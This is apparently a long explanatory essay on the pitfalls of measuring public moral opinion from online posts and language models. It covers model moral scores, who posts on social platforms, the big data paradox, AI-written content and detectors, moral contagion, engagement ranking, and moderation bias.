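| Go to church | 19 | 27 | 11 | 110 | 57 |
| Kill time | 76 | 1 | 16 | 63 | 24 |
| Be moral | 68 | 53 | 121 | 19 | 113 |
| Divorce my wife | 115 | 125 | 96 | 47 | 123 |
| Kill people | 123 | 84 | 67 | 75 | 122 |

The rankings are poor evidence of what the writers believed. They clearly differ between collections, and some differences are plausible, such as the high rank of churchgoing in the religious texts and constitutions. But in the same collection, killing people ranks well above being moral, and in the books from 1510 to 1699, "torture my friend" is among the five most positive actions.

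Some ranks can't come from what a collection contains about the action. The word "divorce" never appears in a collection of news from 1987, yet "divorce my wife" ranks 123rd there. "Travel to Germany" ranks second in the religious texts and constitutions, although the action and the destination never occur together in them. The model may have kept these associations from its original training, or the new training may have changed them indirectly.

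Before retraining, the model also made strange comparisons. Eating animal products scored −0.061, worse than killing people at −0.047. "Harm people" scored −0.058, but "harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people" scored 0.019. Pleasant words can raise the score of a moral violation, as they can in sentiment analysis.

Schramowski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between the program's scores for 100 verbs and the verbs' closeness to pleasant or unpleasant words. Both measures come from text, so the correlation doesn't show that either matches human judgement. The researchers also picked the verbs from the two extremes, which tends to raise a correlation.

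The same group improved the method by using newer language models. In *BERT has a Moral Compass*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019) argue that BERT represents moral values in text more accurately. In 2022, they scored phrases from wrong to right along a single direction in a BERT-based model's vectors. In *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, Ramezani and Xu (2023) report that these scores correlated at 0.79 with ratings by English speakers, about half of whom came from North America and Europe.

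That is a much better test, but most people agree about many of the rated items, such as not killing people. Ramezani and Xu also examined 19 topics, including divorce and abortion, on which the World Values Survey collected opinions in 55 countries. They gave language models a topic and a country, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to endings such as "always justifiable" and "never justifiable". The highest correlation with the survey was 0.41, for GPT-3.

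The models' estimates were more accurate for rich Western countries than for others. For the other countries, GPT-3 rated political violence and wife-beating as more acceptable than survey respondents did. For rich Western countries, it rated homosexuality and divorce as less acceptable than respondents did. Training models on the survey answers improved their estimates for individual countries but made the models worse at predicting the English speakers' ratings.

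Benkler, Mosaphir and colleagues (2023, *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism*) used a classifier to label passages as agreeing with a survey statement, contradicting it or doing neither. This is closer to stance detection than comparing a question with "yes" and "no" is. They applied it to answers that a version of GPT-3 wrote in the role of people from eight countries. The answers were generally more traditional than those of real survey respondents, and the errors were largest for Japan and the Czech Republic, the most secular of the eight.

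## Whose views are in the data?

People can write about a partner's phone on Reddit or X without an editor's approval, but those who do are still a small and unusual part of the public. Some people are offline, many others don't use the platform, most users rarely post about contentious subjects, and a few prolific writers produce much of the text. This biases the data when the people who remain hold different views from those left out, as they often do.

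### From the public to the people who post

People without reliable internet access are the most likely to be missing from online data, and they are hard to count because surveys tend to miss them too. Törnberg (2025) acknowledges this weakness in the American National Election Studies, the large surveys of American citizens he used for *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*. In these surveys, the share of people using no social media rose between 2020 and 2024 by about 12 percentage points among those aged 65 and over and by about 7 points among those under 30.

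Each platform attracts a different part of the online public. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (2025), a survey of 5,022 US adults, found that 84% use YouTube and 71% use Facebook, but only 26% use Reddit, up from 18% in 2021. Smaller shares use X (21%), Threads (8%), Bluesky (4%) and Truth Social (3%). About four in ten college graduates use Reddit, compared with 15% of people with a high school education or less.

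Demographic figures for a whole platform may not hold for one of its forums. Men are more likely than women to use Reddit, yet women wrote most of the AITA comments that Hou and colleagues analysed.

Many social media users read without posting. In Ofcom's British survey of 7,533 people in late 2025, 49% of adult social media users said they actively post, share or comment (*Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles*, 2026). The figure was 61% in 2024, but Ofcom changed its method in between, so the size of the drop is uncertain. More people also worried that their posts could cause them problems later, which is a reason not to write about a partner under one's own name.

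Even fewer people post about politics. Pew Research Center's *70% of U.S. social media users never or rarely post or share* (2021) reports that 70% of users rarely or never post about political or social issues, and four in ten never do. Verasight's *A majority of Americans don't discuss politics on social media* gives similar figures for June 2025, when 8% of 1,000 adults said they often discussed politics there and 33% said they occasionally did. These surveys didn't cover disputes between partners, which may attract different writers.

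People who post about politics also tend to feel more strongly about it. Pew Research Center found that in both parties, users with moderate views were more reluctant to post. Törnberg measured affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly someone feels towards Democrats and towards Republicans. On both Facebook and X, people with a larger gap posted about politics more often.

Some people keep quiet because they expect disagreement. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, privately surveyed members of 12 political subreddits and received 439 responses. They used a language model to suggest topics that could divide each forum, and asked members which of these topics were acceptable to discuss there. Members who believed most of the forum disagreed with them stayed silent 72.1% of the time, and were half as likely to post as members who thought they were in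 the majority.

Zhao and colleagues also found that about 58.6% of active r/politics members described themselves as liberal, but 74.4% of the content shared there came from liberal sources. Part of the gap may come from the forum's rules, which allow links only from approved outlets. Still, anyone who inferred members' politics from the links would overestimate how liberal they are.

### When the writers change

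The political balance of a platform's writers can shift quickly. Törnberg estimated who writes the political posts on X by weighting survey respondents according to how often they said they posted. In 2020, Democratic voters led by about 45 percentage points. By 2024, Republican voters had a small lead, a swing of about 50 points. Democrats kept visiting the platform and still slightly outnumbered Republicans among its users, but they posted much less.

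The estimate is rough, because Törnberg had to convert answers such as "multiple times per day" into assumed numbers of posts. But he used the same conversion in both years, so it probably doesn't explain such a large swing. A researcher who compared political posts on X from 2020 and 2024 could easily mistake a change in who posts for a change in what Americans think.

X's users also changed between 2023 and 2025. Pew found that the share of Republicans using the site rose from 20% to 24%, while the share of Democrats fell from 26% to 19%.

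Switching to a newer platform introduces a different imbalance. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) estimated users' politics from the news sites they linked to. Among users who had shared at least five links to rated sites, 7.2% leaned right and 18.2% were in the centre, which leaves about 75% on the left. People who share news links may be more partisan than other users, but a collection of their posts would not represent the country.

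### The most prolific writers

A minority of Reddit users write most of the comments. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025) covers about 10 million commenters a month. The most active 20% wrote 84% of the comments, while about half of all commenters wrote only one in a month. A simple count of comments would therefore give the average commenter in the top fifth 21 times the weight of the average commenter in the other four fifths.

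*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) describes a forum where 89,346 people started an average of 1.53 threads each, and only 32 started more than 50. First-time posters started around half of each day's threads. On AITA, threads are probably spread across many people in the same way while comments are concentrated among prolific users, since few people have a new conflict to describe every week but anyone can judge other people's conflicts every day. If so, prolific users are a bigger concern for the developer when counting verdicts than when counting stories.

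Researchers sometimes favour active users on purpose. *PolitiSky24* (2025), a dataset of political posts on Bluesky, includes 8,561 users who posted or reposted at least ten times during the study period. This minimum provides enough text for each person, but it excludes people who post less often, who may be more like the general public.

### Language and country

A post in English doesn't reveal which country its writer lives in. A search for "boyfriend" and "phone" could return posts from Leeds, Lagos and Mumbai, but the Mumbai posts would come only from people who discuss their relationships in English. They probably differ in education and income from neighbours who write in Hindi or Marathi. This may be one reason Borenstein and colleagues found almost no match between the values in countries' Reddit forums and those in national surveys.

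People far from an event also write about it differently from those who live through it. *Place and Political Behavior Online during the Los Angeles Blaze* (2026) grouped users by their distance from the fires. Political commentary made up 35% of posts by local people, 52% by people in the wider region, 49% by people elsewhere in the country and 37% by people abroad. Mixing local posts with any of the others would therefore make residents' reactions look more political than they were.

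### Why a larger collection doesn't help

In 2018, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an identity that shows how much systematic error can remain in even a very large collection. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) gives it in this form:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

The error is the average in the data minus the average in the population. N is the number of people in the population, n is the number in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of the view across the population, which is 0.5 if half the population holds it. ρ is the correlation between taking part and holding the view.

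The formula is exact and follows from the definition of correlation. Let R be 1 for people in the data and 0 for everyone else, and let Y be 1 for people who hold the view and 0 for everyone else. The covariance of R and Y equals the error multiplied by n/N. The correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations of R and Y, and the standard deviation of R is √((n/N) × (1 − n/N)). Solving for the error gives the formula.

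Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a country has 260 million adults and half of them think secret phone searches are always wrong. The developer learns the views of the 26 million who post about the subject. The square root is then √(234/26) = 3. If ρ is 0.05, the error is 0.05 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.075, so the developer would estimate that 57.5% of adults hold the view, when 50% do.

That is as large as the typical error of a random sample of about 44 people (0.5/√44 ≈ 0.075), so the 26 million have an effective sample size of about 44.

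A correlation (ρ) of 0.05 reflects a small difference in behaviour, in which 11.5% of people who hold the view post about it, compared with 8.5% of people who don't. If ρ were 0.005, the figures would be 10.15% and 9.85%, and the error would be 0.75 points, similar to that of a random sample of about 4,400. In a random sample of this population, ρ would typically be around 1/√N, or 0.00006.

Collecting more posts of the same kind would make the developer more confident without reducing the error. If participation were ten times lower, at 1.15% and 0.85%, the data would cover 2.6 million people and still show 57.5%. A developer who treated the 26 million as a random sample would calculate a margin of error of about 0.02 percentage points, when the real error is 7.5. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox and summarizes it as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves," as quoted in *Nonprobability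 Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026).

Researchers can calculate ρ for a survey only if they know the true answer, which official counts provide for vaccinations. Bradley and colleagues (2021) used Meng's method to examine large American surveys about COVID-19 vaccination. They concluded that bias in who responded could eliminate almost all the statistical information in two of the surveys.

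*Big data, big problems* (2021) is a reply defending the COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey. It concedes that the survey consistently overestimated vaccination rates, but points out that the survey's purpose was to detect sudden changes, such as a local rise in symptoms, which required a large sample. This defence is reasonable if the bias stays about the same from week to week. Researchers can't assume such stability for social media, as the change in who posts on X shows.

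Polls can also be checked against election results. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) compared a large 2024 poll with the actual votes in each American state, dividing each error by the typical error of a random sample of the same size. For Donald Trump's share, this ratio was more than 10 in the states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas, but stayed within the range that chance could explain in states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming. A large random sample should have a very small error, so even a modest bias produces a high ratio, and the poll wasn't necessarily less accurate in California than in Wyoming.

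No official source counts how many people think it is wrong to read a partner's messages, so the developer can't calculate ρ for that view or tell whether a million posts are as informative as 4,000 randomly sampled respondents or as 40.

### Accounts that don't speak for a member of the public

Some posts don't express anyone's moral view. In 2024, 404 Media quoted a marketer who said upvotes are easy to manipulate and recommended buying old Reddit accounts because people trust them more. A company that sells phone-monitoring software would have a motive to pay for stories in which a secret search exposes a cheating husband.

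Nobody seems to know how common such posts are. 404 Media also reported that two-thirds of removals on Reddit were for spam and 2.7% for content manipulation, but these figures cover only what Reddit and its moderators caught. In July 2026, Tech Brew reported that Reddit was using language models to catch around 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day, and that no reliable estimate exists of how much of the site is AI-generated.

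AI-written text is a separate problem from bots, which are programs that post automatically. A bot can repost a sentence that a person wrote, and a person can ask a chatbot to tidy up a sincere account of a fight with their partner. The edited account may still express the person's own view, but some of its moral vocabulary may come from the chatbot.

Several groups have estimated how much text language models now write. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) and *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examine web pages. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) examines 9 million long comments from 51 subreddits. Pangram, which makes AI detectors, analysed about a million social media posts, and The Decoder reports the results in *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI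 slop*.

| Text | Period | Share attributed to AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, all languages | August 2026 | 24% | Visokay and colleagues |
| Web pages, English | July 2026 | 10% | Bestvater and colleagues |
| Comments on r/politics | Highest month, 2022–24 | 1.3% | La Cava and colleagues |
| Comments on r/teenagers | Highest month, 2022–24 | 8.5% | La Cava and colleagues |
| Reddit, 50–250 words | April–June 2026 | 3% | The Decoder |
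| Reddit, over 250 words | April–June 2026 | 13% | The Decoder |
| X, over 250 words | April–June 2026 | 29% | The Decoder |

The two figures for web pages differ even though both groups used the same detector, Open Pangram. Bestvater and colleagues report the share of pages that the detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English pages and corrected for mistakes. In its simplest form, such a correction is

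true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 10% of pages, wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages and catches 40% of AI-written ones. The true share is then (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.40 − 0.01), or about 23%. These error rates are invented, but they show how figures of 10% and 24% could both describe roughly the same web. The samples also differ, since Visokay and colleagues included pages in every language and excluded very short ones.

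Both figures include pages published before ChatGPT's release. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI writing in more than a third of the pages published since then.

Estimates of how many Reddit comments are AI-written depend heavily on the detector's settings. La Cava and colleagues counted a comment as AI-written only if the detector gave a probability of at least 0.99. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 doubled their estimate. They also found suspicious comments on r/teenagers from before ChatGPT, often repetitive and without punctuation. They attribute these to earlier text generators, but teenagers may have written some of them.

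Pangram's data come from people who installed its browser extension and agreed to share what it scanned. In 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, Pangram's chief executive gives a false-positive rate of about one in 10,000 and argues that the true shares of AI writing are probably higher, because people who install a detector tend to avoid it. That is plausible, but the company estimated the error rate itself and has a commercial interest in the problem.

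Detectors also work better on some writers and programs than others:

- Visokay and colleagues found that one detector, Binoculars, caught only 15.1% of AI-written text in languages other than English.
- In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026), researchers generated replies with several language models and found that two detectors couldn't reliably separate those from DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2 from human writing. They treat their detector results as limits, not as estimates of how much AI text Reddit contains.
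- An older detector flagged 1.9% of Reddit posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by Reddit users in general, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The gap is small, and some of the flagged posts may really have come from AI, but deleting everything a detector flags could remove some groups more than others.

AI-written text probably affects verdicts on AITA less than stories. Pangram classed 98% of Reddit replies as human-written, but found AI text far more often in the posts that start threads. Datomancer's blog post *How much of Reddit is just AI slop* (2025) claims that 23% of AITA posts are "potentially" AI-written, which is too vague to rely on. Human commenters could still give sincere verdicts on a story about a searched phone that a chatbot invented. The story would mainly distort estimates of how often such conflicts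 happen.

AI-written comments could still distort the results when a researcher weights comments by votes. La Cava and colleagues compared scores for AI-written and human comments in 102 combinations of forum and month. The scores clearly differed in 26, and AI-written comments scored higher in 25 of those. Ten of the 26 came from Reddit's relationship-advice forum, which the phone developer would want to use. The comparison didn't account for the comments' topics or their authors' popularity, so it doesn't show that readers prefer AI advice.

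### What researchers are allowed to collect

Until 2023, academic researchers could collect tweets in bulk for free, and an open archive called Pushshift held most of Reddit's public posts. Both platforms then began charging for large-scale API access, and Reddit cut off Pushshift. Many studies therefore rely on older collections. The Twitter collections date from the period when Democrats wrote most of the political content, so they give an outdated picture of who posts there.

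Copies of old Reddit data still circulate. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) took the identifiers of AITA posts from Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data, then requested the posts from Reddit to account for any that had since disappeared. This respects the choice of people who deleted their stories, but two teams that start with the same list a year apart will get different collections.

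Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to data. They can ask a platform directly for material that is already public, which the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, advises them to consider first in its guidance, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. Since 29 October 2025, researchers who pass a vetting process can also request internal data (Agence Europe, *DSA*, 2025). *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) warns that legal, technical and organisational barriers remain.

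The route for vetted researchers covers only very large platforms and search engines, and only research on systemic risks in the EU, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). It therefore excludes smaller forums, even those with useful discussions. It would probably also exclude a study of whether a platform's users think it is wrong to read a partner's messages, although a study of how the platform's design endangers their privacy might qualify.

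## How do platforms change what is said and seen?

Suppose the phone developer collects posts about partners and phones in 2022 and again in 2026, and the later posts are angrier. People may have become less tolerant of snooping, or their opinions may have stayed the same while the platform changed. A platform effect is a change in what people write or see that comes from a site's design, rules or ranking. People can learn to write in a style that gets likes, they can share some posts more than others, and ranking software can show one post to thousands of people and another to almost nobody.

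How much each of these effects matters depends on how the developer collects the posts. Downloading every post that matches a search captures changes in what people write, but mostly avoids the effects of sharing and ranking. Copying posts from the top of users' feeds captures all three. Some datasets also select directly for sharing. For example, one collection of tweets about the 2016 American election contains only those with more than 1,000 retweets.

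### Learning to express outrage

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) tested whether likes and shares lead people to express more outrage. They counted a tweet as outrage if its writer reacted to a perceived moral violation with feelings such as anger or disgust, and blamed someone or wanted to punish them. They expected people to learn both by repeating what others reward (reinforcement learning) and by copying what seems normal around them (norm learning).

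The researchers trained a classifier on 26,000 tweets about five public controversies and applied it to 12.7 million tweets from the histories of 7,331 users. About half of the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the Supreme Court. The others, who were less politically engaged, had tweeted about United Airlines forcibly removing a passenger from a plane.

The researchers used the feedback each user's outrage received on one day to predict how much outrage that user expressed the next day. They adjusted for how often the person tweeted, their number of followers, their outrage over the past week, and the feedback on their other tweets. The last adjustment matters because people who get more likes tend to tweet more of everything.

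When feedback on outrage doubled, for example from a user's usual five likes and shares to ten, users expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. This effect is small. If each doubling added another 3%, feedback would have to double ten times, from 5 to 5,120, before the user expressed about a third more outrage. Brady and colleagues point out that small effects can add up over time and across a network. They also note that people with long posting histories, who responded less to recent feedback, may have already done most of their learning.

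Reinforcement learning theory makes a more specific prediction, which is that people learn from feedback that surprises them. The surprise, or prediction error, is

δ = R − R̄

where R is yesterday's feedback on outrage and R̄ is the average over the previous seven days. A user who averages five likes and gets 12 has a prediction error of 7. Better feedback than usual predicted more outrage in both groups of users. Worse feedback predicted less outrage only among those who had tweeted about Kavanaugh. The researchers suggest that people notice likes more easily than missing likes. If so, users would pick up the habit of outrage more easily than they lose it.

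Users whose networks were more politically extreme expressed more outrage, even after the researchers adjusted for the users' own politics. Feedback had less effect on these users, perhaps because they could already see from their feeds that outrage was welcome. But angry people may also choose to follow extreme accounts, and the researchers can't tell from the tweet histories how much of the difference comes from this choice and how much from learning.

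In two experiments with 120 people each, participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a simulated network. Nine of the tweets expressed outrage for one group, and none did for the other. Participants then spent 30 rounds choosing which of two tweets to post, with an incentive to collect as many likes as possible. On their first choice in the first experiment, people who had seen the outraged feed favoured the outraged tweet by odds of about 5 to 1, while those who had seen the neutral feed favoured the neutral tweet by 1.7 to 1. Outraged tweets then earned more likes on average, and both groups chose them more often as the rounds went on.

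In the second experiment, people who had seen the neutral feed got more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose them. People can therefore learn restraint as well as outrage from likes, depending on what the audience rewards.

The experiments show that feedback can influence what people post, but not how strongly it does so in ordinary life, because participants were trying to win likes and chose between tweets that other people had written. Brady and colleagues also measured the expression of outrage, not the emotion. A woman who learns that "he betrayed me" gets more likes than "I was hurt" may start using the first phrase without being any angrier.

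### Do moral words make posts spread?

In 2017, William Brady and other colleagues reported that moral-emotional words help tweets to spread, an effect they called moral contagion. These are words that carry both moral and emotional meaning, such as "kill", "protest" and "compassion". The researchers counted them in tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and fitted a model of roughly this form:

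ln(expected shares) = b₀ + b₁x + …

where x is the number of moral-emotional words in the tweet. The omitted terms cover other moral and emotional words, the writer's followers, and whether the tweet has a link or an image. The quantity exp(b₁), the incidence rate ratio, is the factor by which each extra word multiplies the expected number of shares. The 2017 estimate was about 1.20. A tweet that would otherwise get ten shares would get 12 with one such word and about 17 with three.

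*The MAD Model of Moral Contagion* (Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel, 2020) attributes the spread of moral-emotional posts to motivation, attention and design. People share these posts to show loyalty to their group, the posts attract attention, and likes and ranking algorithms strengthen both tendencies.

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, questioned whether the evidence supported any of this. They reproduced the original results, with ratios of 1.17, 1.19 and 1.24 for the three subjects. They then applied the same method to 380,471 tweets in six other collections and found a positive effect in only two, those on COVID-19 and the Mueller report into Russian interference in the 2016 election. After they adjusted for followers and the other factors, the effect remained for the Mueller report (1.27) but disappeared for COVID-19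 (1.01). The other four collections lacked the information for a full adjustment.

Burton and colleagues then tested a deliberately absurd explanation for sharing, the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appeared in a tweet. Tweets with more of these letters were shared more in four of the six collections. In five of the six, the letter count predicted sharing better than the number of moral-emotional words did. The letters presumably don't make people share tweets, so the result shows that large collections of tweets contain accidental correlations, which a significance test can't distinguish from real causes.

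The researchers also varied the adjustments and tried removing the 10, 100 or 1,000 most shared tweets. Depending on the collection and these choices, moral-emotional words increased sharing, reduced it or had no effect. All the choices were defensible, since a tweet with 100,000 retweets could reasonably be excluded as an outlier or kept as something a study of sharing should explain.

Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, responded with a replication that had a preregistered analysis and found a ratio of 1.15 in a sample of 849,266. They also combined 27 studies from five laboratories, with a total sample of 4.8 million, and found an average ratio of 1.12 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.19). FORRT's catalogue of replications gives the average as 1.13 in its entry *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in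 social networks*. The current estimate is therefore an increase of 12% or 13% per word, about two-thirds of the original figure.

Registering an analysis in advance stops researchers from choosing the version that gives the result they want. It doesn't resolve the objection about X, Y and Z, because the letters also predicted sharing in several independent collections. Experiments are a better way to address it. In five experiments with a total of 2,498 people, Brady and Van Bavel found that including moral-emotional expressions in political messages made people more willing to share them. Willingness to share in an experiment isn't the same as sharing, but the result is good evidence that the words themselves have some effect. How much of the 12% they cause on real platforms is still unclear, and because 12% is an average, they may have no effect for some topics.

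Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) report much larger effects in *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, a research note from Oxford. They used a language model to label moral content in the three original collections and Burton and colleagues' six. Moral content was associated with more sharing in seven of the nine collections, with ratios from 1.17 to 3.73. These ratios are for moral content, and the model adjusts separately for the number of moral-emotional words, so they don't correct the 12% figure. The note's comparison with dictionaries is also hard to interpret, because its dictionary ratios for COVID-19 and the Mueller report, 1.15 and 1.28, are the same as the ones Burton and colleagues gave for moral-emotional words. The dictionaries and the language model may therefore not be measuring the same thing. The project is unfinished, and a later part will test whether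 moral content causes the sharing.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns politics. Moral language may also help posts about snooping boyfriends spread, but a developer can't assume the figure would be 12%. The safer conclusion is that shares are a poor measure of agreement, since they can depend on how a post is worded as well as the position it takes.

### What a ranked feed shows

Engagement ranking starts with predictions of what each user will do. In April 2023, Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. In a simple version, a post's score is

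score = Σⱼ wⱼpⱼ

where pⱼ is the predicted probability of one kind of engagement and wⱼ is the weight the platform gives it. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. "Couples should agree on rules about phones" has a 4% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06. "Anyone who reads his texts deserves to be dumped" has a 3% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.23. The second post ranks higher although fewer people like it, and many of the replies may be objections.

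Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured how Twitter's ranking changed users' feeds. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. Because the recent tweets came only from followed accounts, comparing the two sets shows what ranking adds beyond the user's choice of whom to follow.

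The table gives the difference between the ranked feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| What participants rated | Ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Author's hostility towards the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
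| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the average tweet in the ranked feed seemed angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological feed. A developer sampling from ranked feeds would therefore get an angrier picture of public opinion, even if every label were correct.

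The last row shows that engagement can be a poor guide to what people want. Users valued the political tweets in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological feed. Earlier experiments at Twitter found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so people can spend longer on a feed whose political tweets they say they would rather not see.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the tweets that each user said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking tweets by stated preferences instead of clicks would therefore remove one distortion but might add another, since a feed that suits its reader can hide how many people disagree. This part of the study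 was exploratory, and each user's feed was drawn from only about 20 tweets.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study captured their feeds only briefly. The platform also affects the chronological feed, because people often follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, and writers may already have learned what kinds of posts it promotes.

### Experiments that change the feed

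A ranked feed could also change what people think. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, so the researchers could study both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

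| Outcome | Change after turning the algorithm on | Change after turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

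Chance could explain all of the changes in the right-hand column. The changes in the middle column are statistically significant but imprecise, because only 1,206 participants had started with the chronological feed. The 95% confidence interval for the Trump investigations runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points. Those 1,206 participants had also rejected the default setting, so they may respond differently from other users. Turning the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index that combines all the questions about policy and current events.

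Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional news organisations. They think the effect of turning it on lasts because people start following conservative activists and keep following them. This would explain why turning the algorithm off had no effect, and it may explain why an earlier experiment that replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on political attitudes.

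Neither change affected party identification or affective polarisation. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a more targeted experiment, which used a browser extension to reorder posts on X without the platform's cooperation. Each time a participant loaded the algorithmic feed, the extension intercepted a batch of 35 posts. A classifier identified the political posts, and a server reordered them according to the participant's experimental group. According to Gauthier and colleagues, moving posts with anti-democratic attitudes and partisan hostility up or down did influence affective polarisation.

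The two results are compatible. Replacing a whole feed changes many things at once, some of which may cancel out, while the extension moved only the posts most likely to affect how people feel about their opponents. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues is more troubling for anyone measuring public morality, because if ranking can change people's opinions on current issues, even a perfect survey will partly measure the platform's effects.

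### How readers misjudge outrage and norms

Readers also tend to see more anger in posts than the writers feel. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility*, Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users how outraged they were around the time they tweeted, and asked other people to judge the writers' outrage from the tweets. The observers consistently inferred more intense outrage than the writers reported. Some writers may have understated their anger to seem reasonable, but their own reports are still better evidence of what they felt than strangers' guesses.

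Human annotators are readers too, so they may also overestimate a writer's outrage. Suppose a writer's outrage is 3 on a scale from 0 to 6, and readers typically see it as 4. Adding annotators will bring the average closer to 4, not 3. A classifier trained on their labels will learn to predict 4, and it will do well when tested against other annotators. Milli and colleagues found similar results using GPT-4's labels and their participants' ratings, which makes careless labelling a less likely explanation for their findings but doesn't rule out an error that people and the model share.

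An annotator who marks a furious sentence as expressing outrage has labelled the text correctly, even if its writer was calm. A researcher who treats that label as a measure of the writer's feelings makes an error. Even then, comparisons between groups hold if readers overestimate everyone's outrage by the same amount, but not if they overestimate it more for people they disagree with.

Ranking can also affect which posts annotators see. Epstein and colleagues took 39% of the posts for their study of values from X's algorithmic feed and the rest from the feed of accounts that users followed. Using both feeds lets researchers compare them to see what the ranking added, which they could not do with posts from the algorithmic feed alone.

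Misreading one person's anger is different from misjudging how many people share it. The second mistake can happen even if readers understand every post perfectly. Suppose a share q of users condemn an act, write a times as many posts about it as everyone else, and have their posts shown v times as often. The share of displayed posts that condemn the act is then

s = qav / (qav + 1 − q)

Suppose 20% of users condemn secret phone searches, and they each write three times as many posts as other users, with twice the exposure per post. Their share of what readers see is then s = 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.8) = 60%. A reader who treats the feed as a representative sample of opinion will think that most users condemn such searches, when only one in five does.

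This false impression can affect what people write next. Participants in the experiments by Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues copied the outrage they saw in a feed of 12 tweets. People who believe they are in the minority may also keep quiet. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* suggests that a small group of condemners could attract others who see their posts, which would make the group more visible and attract still more. The paper offers this as a possible explanation of online shaming and calls for experiments to test it. If it is right, the number of people who join in reflects how many saw the first complaints more than how many objected at the start.

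### Posts that disappear before collection

Moderators remove posts that break a site's rules, and writers delete posts they regret. Neither kind of removal is random. If a relationship forum banned advice on installing spyware, for example, its moderators would remove more comments from people who think monitoring a partner is acceptable than from people who think it is wrong.

Suppose 30% of comments defend secret monitoring, and moderators remove half of these and 5% of the rest. Out of every 100 comments, 15 defences and 66.5 other comments remain, so the developer will find that 18% of comments defend monitoring. The developer can't tell from the remaining comments that others were removed, and can't recover the original 30% without knowing the removal rates. Strict rules may also stop people from writing such comments, and even a complete record of removals wouldn't include comments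 that were never written.

The number of deleted posts researchers find depends partly on how soon they look. Epstein and colleagues started with 151,740 distinct English posts from participants' feeds and dropped 2,004 deleted posts (1.3%) and 6,025 private ones (4.0%) before annotation. The 1.3% covers only posts that were still available to appear in someone's feed, so it excludes any that X had already removed.

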